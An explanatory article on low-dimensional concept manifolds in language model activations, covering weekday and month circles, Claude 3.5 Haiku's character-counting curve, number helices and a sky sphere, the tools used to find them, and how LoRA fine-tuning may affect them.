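# Low-dimensional concept manifolds in language models and their stability under fine-tuning

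## Activations, manifolds and fine-tuned variants

A concept manifold is a low-dimensional, often curved set of points in the high-dimensional space of a language model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Position on the manifold corresponds to the value of a concept. In the best-known example, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the points for Monday to Sunday lie around a circle in calendar order in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Researchers who study models' internals want to know where these shapes come from and whether the models' behaviour depends on them. They also build tools that use activations, for example to detect harmful requests. Researchers usually find these shapes and build these tools using one particular model, which developers then train further, often many times and for different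 purposes.

### Activations and the residual stream

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. An activation is the vector the model computes for one token at one layer. All of a model's activations have the same length, called the model's width. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, gives a width of 4,096 and 32 layers for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 8 billion parameters, and a width of 16,384 and 126 layers for the 405-billion-parameter model. For a prompt of 20 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B thus computes 640 activations, or about 2.6 million numbers.

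Each layer computes an output from the vector that reaches it and the vectors of earlier tokens, then adds that output to the vector it received. The running sum of the layers' outputs is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies this sum by one more matrix to get a score for every token that could come next. Most studies of concept manifolds take their activations from the residual stream and treat each vector's 4,096 numbers as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, called the activation space.

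### Directions, subspaces and manifolds

A direction in activation space is a vector whose length is ignored. If v is a direction scaled to length one, the dot product v·x is how far the activation x extends along it. A linear subspace is the set of all sums of multiples of a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line through the origin, and two non-parallel directions give a plane through the origin. A manifold only has to look like a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional flat space close up. On a larger scale it can bend, and it can close on itself, as a circle does.

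"Dimension" can mean two things here: the intrinsic dimension of a shape, which is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it, or the dimension of the smallest subspace that contains the whole shape. A circle has an intrinsic dimension of one, because a single angle locates any point on it, but the smallest subspace that contains it is a two-dimensional plane. The surface of a sphere has an intrinsic dimension of two and needs a three-dimensional subspace.

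A curve can occupy several dimensions even though one coordinate locates every point on it. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) plots GPT-2's activations for the years of the twentieth century and shows a single curve winding through three dimensions, the most that a plot can show. The paper suggests why training might produce such bends. Much of what a layer does to its input is linear, so a later layer can most easily use functions of a value z that it can get by projection. An arc in a plane is enough if later layers use only z itself. If they also use z², the curve has to extend into a further direction that carries z², and so on for higher powers. To make every polynomial up to order p available in this way, the paper's construction uses p + 2 dimensions, so a curve that serves quadratic functions would occupy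 four. The paper presents this as a working hypothesis, and the argument is about what would be useful to a network, not a measurement of what training does.

The days of the week give only seven points, so a circle drawn through them is an interpretation. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah suggests that if a model placed "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence for a continuous shape rather than a handful of separate concepts that happen to sit near each other.

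### What a curved shape adds to the linear representation hypothesis

Much of the field relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent concepts as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that had used the phrase by December 2025, 447 of them from that year, and they complain that it does not mean the same thing in all of them. The strong version of the hypothesis is that every concept a network uses is a direction, and the weak version is that some are. A single counterexample, such as the weekday circle, refutes the strong version. Almost no experiment could refute the weak version, so Lee and colleagues doubt that it should be called a hypothesis. They also point out that the best-known mathematical derivations of linear structure cover only a model's last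 layer, whereas the weekday and month circles appear in intermediate layers.

Engels and colleagues divide the hypothesis differently, and their division is the more useful one for curved shapes. On their account it makes two claims:

1. Each concept lies along a one-dimensional line.
2. The model's state is a sparse sum of such concepts, meaning that only a few of the many possible concepts contribute to any one activation.

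The weekday circle contradicts the first claim but not the second. Olah makes almost the same distinction in the Anthropic note. He argues that the essential properties are that concepts combine by addition and that scaling corresponds to a concept's intensity. Concepts that need two or three dimensions are a minor complication if these properties hold, but if they don't, he writes, "it's back to the drawing board".

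Modell and colleagues write the extended hypothesis as a formula. In slightly simplified notation, an activation is

x = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + ρ₃v₃ + …

with one term for each concept present in the text. The number ρ (never negative) says how strongly the concept is present, and v is a vector of length one inside a small subspace that belongs to that concept. Under the ordinary hypothesis, v is the same for every text. A curved shape adds exactly one thing: v may move about within its subspace, and where it points gives the concept's value. For "Tuesday" and "Friday" the weekday term has the same subspace and perhaps the same strength, but v points to different places on the loop.

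A loop in a plane keeps the weekdays in order and places Sunday next to Monday. If a model instead placed the days along a single line from Monday to Sunday, those two neighbouring days would be the farthest apart. If it gave each day its own direction at right angles to the other six, Tuesday would be no closer to Wednesday than to Saturday.

### Four tools

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which activations spread out most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining spread, and so on. Researchers plot the first two or three components to look for shapes. PCA doesn't use information about which concept the researcher is studying, so it can miss that concept's shape. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) note in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that PCA misses a subspace that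 does not line up with the directions of greatest variance. A two-dimensional plot can also hide part of a shape. When Modell and colleagues added a third component to their plots of the weekday and month circles in Mistral 7B, they found that the loops also rise and fall along it.

A probe is a simple predictor that takes an activation and estimates a property of the text. Probes are usually linear and compute a score w·x + b, where x is the activation and the weights w and offset b are learned from labelled examples. Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* that only the component of x along w affects the score, so moving an activation any distance at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. A probe with one w therefore recovers only one coordinate, while recovering an angle on a circle requires two coordinates.

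A linear probe can score poorly because it targets the wrong concept, so a low score does not show that a concept is absent or curved. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small GPT model trained on Othello move lists. The researchers' first linear probes, for black against white pieces, reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, whereas linear probes for "my piece" against "your piece" reached 99 per cent.

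A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to find the concepts without labels. It consists of an encoder, which turns an activation x into a long list of numbers z, and a decoder, which turns z back into an approximation x̂ of the activation:

z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b), x̂ = Dz + c

Here E and D are matrices, b and c are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖² plus a penalty on the size of z, and the penalty leaves most entries of z at zero, making z a sparse code. Each column of D is a direction, which researchers call a feature, and a feature "fires" on a token when its entry in z is above zero. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) uses Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs with 16,384 features per layer for activations of 3,584 numbers. Researchers often compare SAEs by the fraction of variance unexplained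 (FVU), the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction misses. Because each SAE feature is a fixed direction, no single feature can follow a loop. Engels and colleagues argue that the sparsity penalty will make an SAE cover a two-dimensional concept with many features in the same plane, and their search for circles starts from such groups.

A steering vector changes the model's output, whereas the other tools only read activations. While the model runs, one replaces the activation x with x + αv, where v is the steering vector and α sets the strength. The vector v is often the mean activation over texts with some property minus the mean over texts without it. On a curved shape, the same conceptual change can require different vectors at different points. If the days of the week lie on a circle, the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from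 Thursday to Friday, so no fixed vector moves every day to the next.

A probe's weights and a steering vector are both lists of 4,096 numbers, and people sometimes use one as the other. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why they are different objects. Suppose a change to a model turns every activation x into Ax, where A is an invertible matrix. The steering vector v would have to become Av to keep its effect, while the probe's weights w would have to become A⁻ᵀw to keep its scores, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse of A, transposed. These corrections are the same if A only rotates or reflects the space, but they differ if A also stretches some directions more than others, and applying the steering vector's correction to the probe can then make its scores wrong. Fine-tuning may not act on activations as a single matrix, but even if it did,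 showing that one tool still works on the changed model would not show that the other does.

### Fine-tuning and its products

A model's activations change with every prompt, while its weights, the numbers in its matrices, are fixed after training. Fine-tuning continues training from the weights of an existing model, called the base model, to produce a variant of it. The base model has usually been trained only to predict the next token of ordinary text.

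Developers can train a base model further in several ways. In instruction tuning, they train it on requests paired with good answers, so that it replies to a question where the base model might simply continue the text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring rule or a second model rates them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Chat models often go through both. Distillation trains a model on text written by a stronger model. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the distilled models in Tsatsos's study by fine-tuning existing base models on 800,000 examples curated with its reasoning model R1, without using reinforcement learning at that stage.

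Each of these can alter every weight in the model, which is full fine-tuning, or only a small addition to the weights. The most common small addition is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze the original weight matrix W₀ and add a trainable change to it:

W = W₀ + ΔW, ΔW = BA

For a d × d matrix, B is d × r and A is r × d, where the rank r is small. In practice, one also multiplies BA by a constant α/r (this α is unrelated to steering strength). B starts as all zeros, so the variant is identical to the base model when training begins.

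In Llama-3.1-8B, two of the matrices in each layer's attention component have 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns. Full fine-tuning of one of them adjusts all 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 of its numbers. A rank-16 LoRA adapter for the same matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, 1/128 as many. Prasanth K reports that a rank-16 adapter for the whole of Gemma-2-9B has 17.9 million parameters, or 0.19 per cent of the model's total.

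A small change in the weights can cause a large or complex change in the activations. One adapted matrix adds BAx to its output, and this addition always lies in a subspace of at most r dimensions. Later layers process the altered vector and have adapters of their own, so the total change in the residual stream can leave that subspace. According to Prasanth K, the number of dimensions this change effectively fills depends on the input texts and may be substantially larger than r.

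LoRA also lets variants take up little storage. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file for one fine-tuned version from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, using rank 4 on two kinds of attention matrix. A hundred versions, including the shared base model, then take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. A thousand adapters would take up a tenth as much space as the base model, so a company could keep thousands of variants of one model, one for every customer or even every user.

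A single Gemma Scope SAE, for one layer, has about 117 million weights, more than six times as many as the rank-16 adapter for the entire model. A new set for all 42 layers would have about 4.9 billion, over half the size of Gemma-2-9B. A probe is tiny by comparison, but as Tsatsos points out, refitting one for each new variant means collecting labelled prompts, extracting the variant's activations and training again. Fitting each tool once on the base model and applying it unchanged to every variant would avoid this work. For that to work, a structure such as the weekday circle has to stay in the same plane as well as keep its shape. If the circle kept its shape but moved to a different plane, the old probe would no longer find it.

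## Concepts whose values form curves, circles and spheres

### The weekday and month circles

Engels and colleagues found the weekday circle through a general search for concepts that take up more than one dimension. They used existing SAEs for GPT-2 and trained their own for layers 8, 16 and 24 of Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE features whose directions have a high cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular). For each group, they rebuilt many activations from that group's features alone, ran PCA on the result and looked at the plots. In layer 7 of GPT-2, the plot for one group showed the weekdays in a ring, another showed the months, and a third showed the years of the twentieth century. The search also found weekdays and months in Mistral.

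The ring usually appears in the second and third principal components. The first component measures how strongly the concept is present, and the ring's radius grows along it, so the full shape is closer to a cone. This fits Modell and colleagues' formula, with the strength ρ as the distance from the cone's tip and v as the position on the ring.

Points that fill a plane do not by themselves show a two-dimensional concept, because two unrelated one-dimensional concepts would fill a plane too. Engels and colleagues therefore define when a multi-dimensional feature is irreducible. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts a and b in either of these ways:

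- The parts are statistically independent, so that p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). The latitude and longitude of place names might behave like this.
- The points are a mixture of two separate sets, and one set has b = 0 throughout, so it needs fewer dimensions. Dog breeds would be an example if each breed had its own direction and only one could be present at a time.

A circle meets neither condition. On a circle of radius one, x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y, however the axes are rotated. A straight line also contains at most two points of the circle.

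Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues turned the two conditions into scores. The first is the smallest mutual information (how much knowing one coordinate reduces uncertainty about the other) across all rotations of the axes. The second is the largest share of points that a narrow straight band can cover. Among 1,000 groups of GPT-2 features, the weekday, month and year groups ranked 9th, 28th and 15th on the two scores combined. The researchers could not say whether the eight groups ranked above the weekdays have a meaning that they had missed.

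Seven tight clusters do worse on the band score than a filled circle, because a line through two of the days covers two sevenths of the points. Points between the days would therefore strengthen the case. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very late on Monday" shift Mistral's activation towards the next day, but *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) argues that the ring behaves more like seven separate states.

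To test whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote 49 weekday prompts, such as "Two days from Monday is", and 144 month prompts, such as "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of the weekday prompts and 143 of the month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 has both circles but answered only 8 and 10, about what guessing would give, so a model can evidently have the circles without being able to do this arithmetic.

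To intervene on the two larger models, Engels and colleagues numbered the days α = 0 to 6, reduced the activations on the day's token to their first five principal components, and fitted a linear probe whose two outputs are cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7). To turn Monday into Thursday, they set those two coordinates to Thursday's point on the ideal circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. This uses Thursday's label but copies nothing else from a Thursday prompt. In early layers, the intervention shifted the answer almost as much as copying the whole activation from a prompt about the other day, and usually more than copying all five principal components. The effect drops off around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the last token of the prompt. The researchers also tried points well inside and outside the circle in layer 5 of Mistral, and concluded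 that the angle encodes the day.

They then repeated the experiment in the plane that the SAE search had found. They measured the score of the original answer minus the score of the new one, so a lower number means a more effective intervention. At layer 8, where they had fitted both, the SAE plane gave −2.01 and the ordinary circular probe −2.58. At layer 6, without refitting, the SAE plane still gave −2.32, while the probe's effect vanished (0.029). A probe that works best at the layer where it was fitted can therefore work less well than the alternative at another layer, even a nearby one in the same model.

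### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of limited width, and a model trained on them has to predict where each line ends. It receives only tokens, which carry no character counts. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In one of the paper's prompts, lines have at most 50 characters, and the third line has reached 42 at the words "also called". If the next word is "tin", it fits, bringing the line to 46 characters. If the next word is "aluminum", it would bring the line to 51, so the model should predict a line break.

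For their measurements, the researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and rewrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line of a text, Haiku places the breaks correctly with high probability at every width.

Their first attempts used probes and made little progress. In hindsight, they write, the probes targeted quantities that the model does not represent cleanly. They made more progress with a crosscoder, which is similar to an SAE, with ten million features. By tracing which features raise or lower which others on the "aluminum" prompt, they found features for the current position in the line, the line's width and the number of characters remaining.

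**The shape of the count.** A linear probe after layer 1 recovers the character count with an R² of 0.985, meaning that its predictions explain 98.5 per cent of the variance in the count. This shows that the count rises along one direction, but the activations may also bend in others. Gurnee and colleagues computed a centroid, the mean activation, for each count from 1 to 150 in layer 2, and ran PCA on the 150 centroids. They needed six components to capture 95 per cent of the variance. The centroids lie along one twisting curve, which looks like a helix in the first three components and more tangled in the next three. The curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and lies almost entirely within a six-dimensional subspace.

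Ten crosscoder features cover this curve. Each fires over a range of character counts that overlaps with its neighbours' ranges, so about two are usually active at once. On the word "called", for instance, a feature for roughly 35 to 55 characters fires together with one for roughly 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count grows. Rebuilding the activations from these ten features alone gives nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the feature directions. The researchers compare the features to place cells, which are neurons that fire when an animal is in a particular location. Crosscoders of other sizes produced features with very similar ranges. This is some evidence that larger dictionaries don't simply cut a manifold into finer pieces, although a few features did split according to the width of the line.

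Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, compute the number of characters since the last line break in the model's first two layers. A counting head attends back to that line break. The share of its attention that the break receives gives a rough estimate of the count, equal to the number of tokens since the break times an average token length of about four characters. The head then corrects for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. In the first layer, each head's output lies almost along a straight ray, and the sum of these outputs forms the curve. Five first-layer heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97.

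The model represents the width of each completed line at its line-break token, on a second curve much like the one for the current line's character count. Other attention heads compare the count with the width. A head turns the current activation into a query vector and each earlier activation into a key vector, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest dot product with the query. In the heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these two transformations rotate the curves so that the count i lines up with a width slightly larger than i. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break only when the current line is almost full, whatever the width is.

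A single boundary head would leave some values ambiguous, since the first head in the plotted layer gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output varies most between 0 and 10 characters and between 15 and 20, while a second head's varies most between 10 and 20 and a third's between 5 and 15. The heads' summed outputs trace a planar curve that separates all the relevant values, and two principal components capture 92 per cent of its variance.

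**Predicting the line break.** About nine tenths of the way through its layers, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the likely next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. An activation that carries both is roughly the sum of a vector for each, and a flat boundary separates the sums where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A boundary that Gurnee and colleagues computed from averaged activations also worked on individual activations, with an AUC of 0.91 (the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true line break above a randomly chosen non-break). Some of the remaining error comes from Haiku's uncertainty about the next word.

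Two interventions support this account. When the researchers removed the count's subspace in an early layer, the model's predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break. They also changed the count on the "aluminum" prompt. Within the six dimensions, in three adjacent early layers, they subtracted the mean activation for the true count and added the mean for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line.

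The mechanism also predicted an error. Some of the heads that normally attend to the last line break also attend to the string "@@", which in logs of code changes marks a place where counting might need to start. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, where it has no such function, disrupted the prediction of the line break. Of 180 two-character strings, most had a moderate effect, and the few with a large effect looked mostly like code or delimiters. It is not yet known how the model derives one overall width from several earlier lines.

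These results all come from one model, whose weights are not public, but researchers have found the same kind of curve in other models. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares the character-count curve of a base model with the curves of LoRA variants trained on line breaking.

### Why the count needs a curve

Suppose no activation may have a length above 1, and 150 counts have to be told apart despite some noise. Spaced evenly along a single ray from the origin, neighbouring counts are only about 0.0067 apart. Spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, they are 2 sin(π/150) ≈ 0.042 apart. Now take six dimensions and give the count n the coordinates

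(1/√3) · (cos θ, sin θ, cos 2θ, sin 2θ, cos 3θ, sin 3θ), where θ = 2πn/150.

Every point still has length 1, but neighbours are now about 0.090 apart, more than twice as far as on the circle. The curve bends more, which makes it longer and leaves more room between counts. At the other extreme, giving each count its own direction, at right angles to all the others, would put every pair √2 apart, but it would take 150 dimensions and, as with the weekdays, lose the order.

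Because of the extra bending, the cosine similarity between two counts on the six-dimensional curve falls and then rises again as they get farther apart. It reaches zero at a distance of about 19 counts, drops to −0.44 at about 31, and returns to slightly above zero near 53. Gurnee and colleagues call such rebounds ringing and see them in Haiku's centroids, probes and feature directions. Curves built from sines and cosines, like the one above, account for at most 10 per cent less of the variance in Haiku's centroids than the same number of principal components, which account for the most variance possible.

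A simulation without a language model produced similar ripples. The researchers placed 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions and made each point attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled loop. In three dimensions the loop resembles the seam of a baseball, as do some of the curves that Modell and colleagues plotted for colours and dates.

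A curve separates values better, and a model can also rotate it, which the boundary heads depend on. If the count and the width were each a single number, a head could only multiply them, and the product would keep growing as either number grew instead of peaking when the line is nearly full.

These arguments show that a rippled curve would be a good solution, but not that training finds it for that reason. Chaudhari does report in *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* that, in a small transformer trained only on line breaking, the counting curve emerges abruptly at about the time the predictions become accurate.

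### Numbers on a helix

For whole numbers, the shape combines a line with several circles. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B on sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answer correctly 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent of the time. In GPT-J's activations for the numbers 0 to 360, they found repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The first principal component for 0 to 99 is close to a straight line. So they modelled the activation for a number a as a matrix C times the vector

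B(a) = (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), …), with one cosine and one sine for each of the periods T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

With a single period, this is an ordinary helix. With four periods, B(a) has nine entries, but sin(πa) is zero for every whole number, so the shape occupies up to eight dimensions. The period-10 terms encode the last digit, and the period-2 term distinguishes odd from even. Kantamneni and Tegmark chose the period of 100 partly because our number system is decimal. They chose the form of this shape in advance and fitted it to the data, whereas a search that used no labels found the weekday circle.

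To test the helix fit against alternatives, the researchers ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with either the real activation for the right number or a fitted approximation of it, and measured how much the score of the correct answer rose. The real activation raised it by 8.34 at the best layer, and the helix by 7.21. Nine principal components of the real activation raised it by 6.13, and a polynomial with nine terms by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no such effect.

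On some other tasks the helix did worse than the principal components. For integer division by 5, the helix raised the score by 4.55 and the principal components raised it by 5.24. The corresponding figures were 5.16 and 6.65 for multiplication by 1.5, and 4.56 and 4.77 for solving x − a = 0. Number activations therefore seem to contain something that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also propose a mechanism for addition, in which the model combines the helices for a and b into one for a + b, much like adding hours on a clock face. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 move the two helices to the last token, the feed-forward parts of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later layers use it to produce the answer. The researchers could not isolate the step that combines the helices, and the evidence for the mechanism is weaker in Llama-3.1-8B.

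Models other than these three also seem to represent numbers periodically. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports periodic representations in six models from three families. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), the periodic patterns appear universally, but only some combinations of data, architecture, tokenizer and optimiser make number classes linearly separable. A probe that works on one model's numbers could therefore fail on another's, even if both models show the same periods.

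*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that Llama-3.1-8B also uses its base-10 number representation to compute "six months after August". The month lies on a circle at its own token, as Engels and colleagues found, but the model does the addition in the number space, with the same neurons that it uses for ordinary sums, and converts the result back into a month in late layers. Moving the activation around the circle would still change the answer, because the circle supplies the input. The interventions by Engels and colleagues therefore show that the model reads the day or month from the circle, but not that it adds by moving around it.

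### The night sky as a sphere

The shapes so far are all curves, but Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, looked for a surface. They took 188 objects in the night sky (85 bright stars, all 88 constellations and 15 galaxies, nebulae and clusters) and put the name of each into 25 unfinished sentences that don't mention coordinates, such as "in star atlases X lies close to". They ran the sentences through seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters, several of them instruction-tuned, and recorded the activation at the last token.

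Berdnikov and Liokumovich fitted a linear map from the first eight principal components to the three coordinates of each object on a unit sphere, then used it to predict the position of an object left out of the fit. At the best layers, six of the seven models reached an R² of 0.65 to 0.85, with a median error between 12 and 21 degrees. Random guesses would have a median error of 90 degrees, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the predictions are in roughly the right part of the sky.

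Leaving one object out is a less strict test than it sounds, because "Orion" stays in the fit when "Betelgeuse", one of its stars, is left out. Placing stars near their constellations would explain part of the score, but not how the constellations are arranged around the whole sphere.

Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no evidence for the obvious alternative to a sphere, a flat star chart. They compared the distances between objects in activation space with those that each model of the sky predicts. A flat chart needs a coordinate for right ascension, the sky's equivalent of longitude, that jumps from 360 back to 0 degrees at one edge, and this coordinate contributed nothing to the fit. They also found no consistent link between an activation's distance from the sphere's centre and a star's real distance from Earth. They describe the sphere as the first irreducible shape found in a language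 model that is both curved and more than one-dimensional.

It is unclear how models use the sphere. On more general prompts, such as "the temperature of X is", it almost disappears from the first eight components. The exception among the seven models, gpt-oss-120b, shows only a weak sphere, yet when asked directly it gives the coordinates of over 70 per cent of the objects to within one degree. A model can evidently give accurate coordinates without a prominent sphere at the last token. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the activations, so the evidence for the sphere is weaker than the evidence for the weekday circle or the character count.

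### Where simple shapes fail to appear

Well-documented cases are a biased sample because researchers write up the shapes that come out clearly. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, instead chose four tasks in advance and looked for the character-counting geometry in each, using Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B. The tasks involve the nesting depth of a bracket, the indentation of a line of Python code, the row and column of a cell in a text table, and the order of magnitude of a number. For each variable, they computed one centroid per value and counted the principal components needed to capture 90 per cent of the variance among the centroids.

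| Variable | Components for 90% of variance | Best probe result on new data, across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth (0–10) | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Table column (0–8) | 1 | 98–99.6% correct |
| Indentation (0–5) | 2–3, but 1 in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B | 94–95% correct |
| Table row (0–14) | 3–4 in Gemma, 1 in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B | 75–82% correct |
| Order of magnitude (0–8) | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

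Bassi and Tomar argue that a clean one-dimensional shape appears where the model can compute the variable locally from the token's identity. Indentation and table rows, they say, require the model to combine information from several positions, and order of magnitude requires it to extract meaning. The centroids for order of magnitude show no clear progression, and none of the 20 SAE features that vary most with it rises or falls steadily, in any layer they checked of either Gemma model.

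The pattern is a useful warning that a good probe score does not imply a simple shape, but it is weaker as an explanation. Neither of the "local" variables depends on the token alone, since a bracket's depth depends on which earlier brackets are still open, and a column number depends on the separators earlier in the row. The bracket result is also the weakest in the table. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroids for depths 2 to 10 point in almost the same direction and only depth 0 stands apart, so the single component may mostly separate "not nested" from everything else. The bracket probes reached 99 per cent on their training data but little more than half that on new data. Qwen3-4B does not fit the rule either, because two variables that should need several dimensions collapse to one in its middle layers. Bassi and Tomar call the classification tentative.

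In this comparison, "one-dimensional" means that the centroids lie close to a straight line, with one component capturing over 90 per cent of the variance. The character count in Haiku is one-dimensional in the intrinsic sense, but its centroids needed six components. Bassi and Tomar's measure would class it as higher-dimensional, which fits their explanation, since counting characters means combining information from many tokens. A concept that needs four or five components could therefore still form a curve. For order of magnitude, averaging may also hide a curve, because the centroid for two-digit numbers averages over everything from 10 to 99, which would cancel much of a helix with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

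The comparison reproduces parts of the Haiku mechanism in separate models. In the Gemma models, SAE features cover the range of bracket depths somewhat as Haiku's features cover the character counts. In Qwen3-4B, some attention heads strongly rearrange the indentation centroids while keeping them in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with counts. Bassi and Tomar could not check Qwen3-4B for the features because no public SAEs existed for it. They also swapped the three main directions of each shape between tokens with different values, and the probes' accuracy collapsed. Swapping random directions had almost no effect in nearly every case. This shows where the information used by the probes is located, but the experiment did not measure whether the models' own output depends on it.

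*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (2026) examines several ordered concepts in a pretrained language model, including months and size adjectives (from very small to "gigantic"). The size adjectives form the tightest ordering. Each concept occupies its own subspace, with no sign of a common scale for all ordered concepts.

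## How word statistics produce these shapes

The weekday and month circles appear in models that OpenAI, Mistral AI and Meta trained separately, so the cause is probably something these models share. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, argue that the cause is the text the models were trained on. Writers mention January near February more often than near July, and other months follow much the same pattern. Karkada and colleagues prove that a simple kind of language model has to place the months on a circle if how often two months occur together depends only on the interval between them.

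### From co-occurrence to a circle

The proof concerns word embedding models such as word2vec, which give every word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. These models learn only from how often pairs of words occur near each other. Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a random pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ be the overall frequency of word i. The theory works with a table of similarities, one for each pair of words:

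Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

The entry is zero for two words that co-occur as often as they would by chance. For two words that co-occur three times as often as they would by chance, it is (3 − 1)/[½(3 + 1)] = 1.

Training word2vec approximately chooses vectors whose dot products match M as closely as the number of dimensions allows. The best vectors are built from the eigenvectors of M, which are the vectors that M stretches without turning. The stretch factor is called the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, gives every word one coordinate, so the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues spread the words out most. If M has the symmetry described above, its eigenvectors for the months are sines and cosines.

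An example with the seven days of the week and invented similarities shows why. Suppose the similarity is 1 between a day and itself, 0.5 between neighbouring days, 0.2 between days two apart and 0.1 between days three apart, counting the shorter way around the week. Monday's row of the matrix is then (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5), and each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front.

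Number the days j = 0 to 6 and take a wave that completes k cycles in a week, vⱼ = cos(2πkj/7). Multiplying the matrix by this wave gives, for each day, the sum of the wave's values on all seven days weighted by similarity. Write c for the similarity at distance d. The two days at that distance from day j together contribute

c · [cos(2πk(j + d)/7) + cos(2πk(j − d)/7)] = 2c · cos(2πkd/7) · vⱼ

The factor in front of vⱼ is the same for every day, so the matrix stretches the wave and leaves its form alone. Adding up the distances gives the eigenvalue:

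λₖ = 1 + 2 · [0.5 cos(2πk/7) + 0.2 cos(4πk/7) + 0.1 cos(6πk/7)]

For k = 1, the bracket is 0.312 − 0.045 − 0.090 = 0.177, and the eigenvalue is 1.35. A sine wave with the same k gives the same result, so every eigenvalue except the one for k = 0 occurs twice.

| Cycles per week (k) | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring | Radius of the circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60, once | removed | none |
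| 1 | 1.35, twice | 61.6% | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.54, twice | 24.6% | 0.39 |
| 3 | 0.30, twice | 13.8% | 0.29 |

The constant component, k = 0, gives all the days the same coordinate, so PCA removes it when it subtracts the mean. The two components with eigenvalue 1.35 put day j at 0.62 · (cos(2πj/7), sin(2πj/7)), which is a circle in calendar order. In the other four dimensions, the days go twice around one smaller circle and three times around another, which adds ripples to the main circle. Together, all the components reproduce the similarities exactly. For Monday and Tuesday, the contributions are 0.371 (from the constant component), 0.241, −0.034 and −0.078, which add up to 0.5.

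The symmetry alone guarantees the sines and cosines, but the calendar order depends on similarity falling with distance. If the similarities at distances 1, 2 and 3 were 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 instead, the waves with two cycles per week would have the largest eigenvalue, 1.22. PCA would still show a ring, but the days around it would be in the order Monday, Friday, Tuesday, Saturday, Wednesday, Sunday, Thursday.

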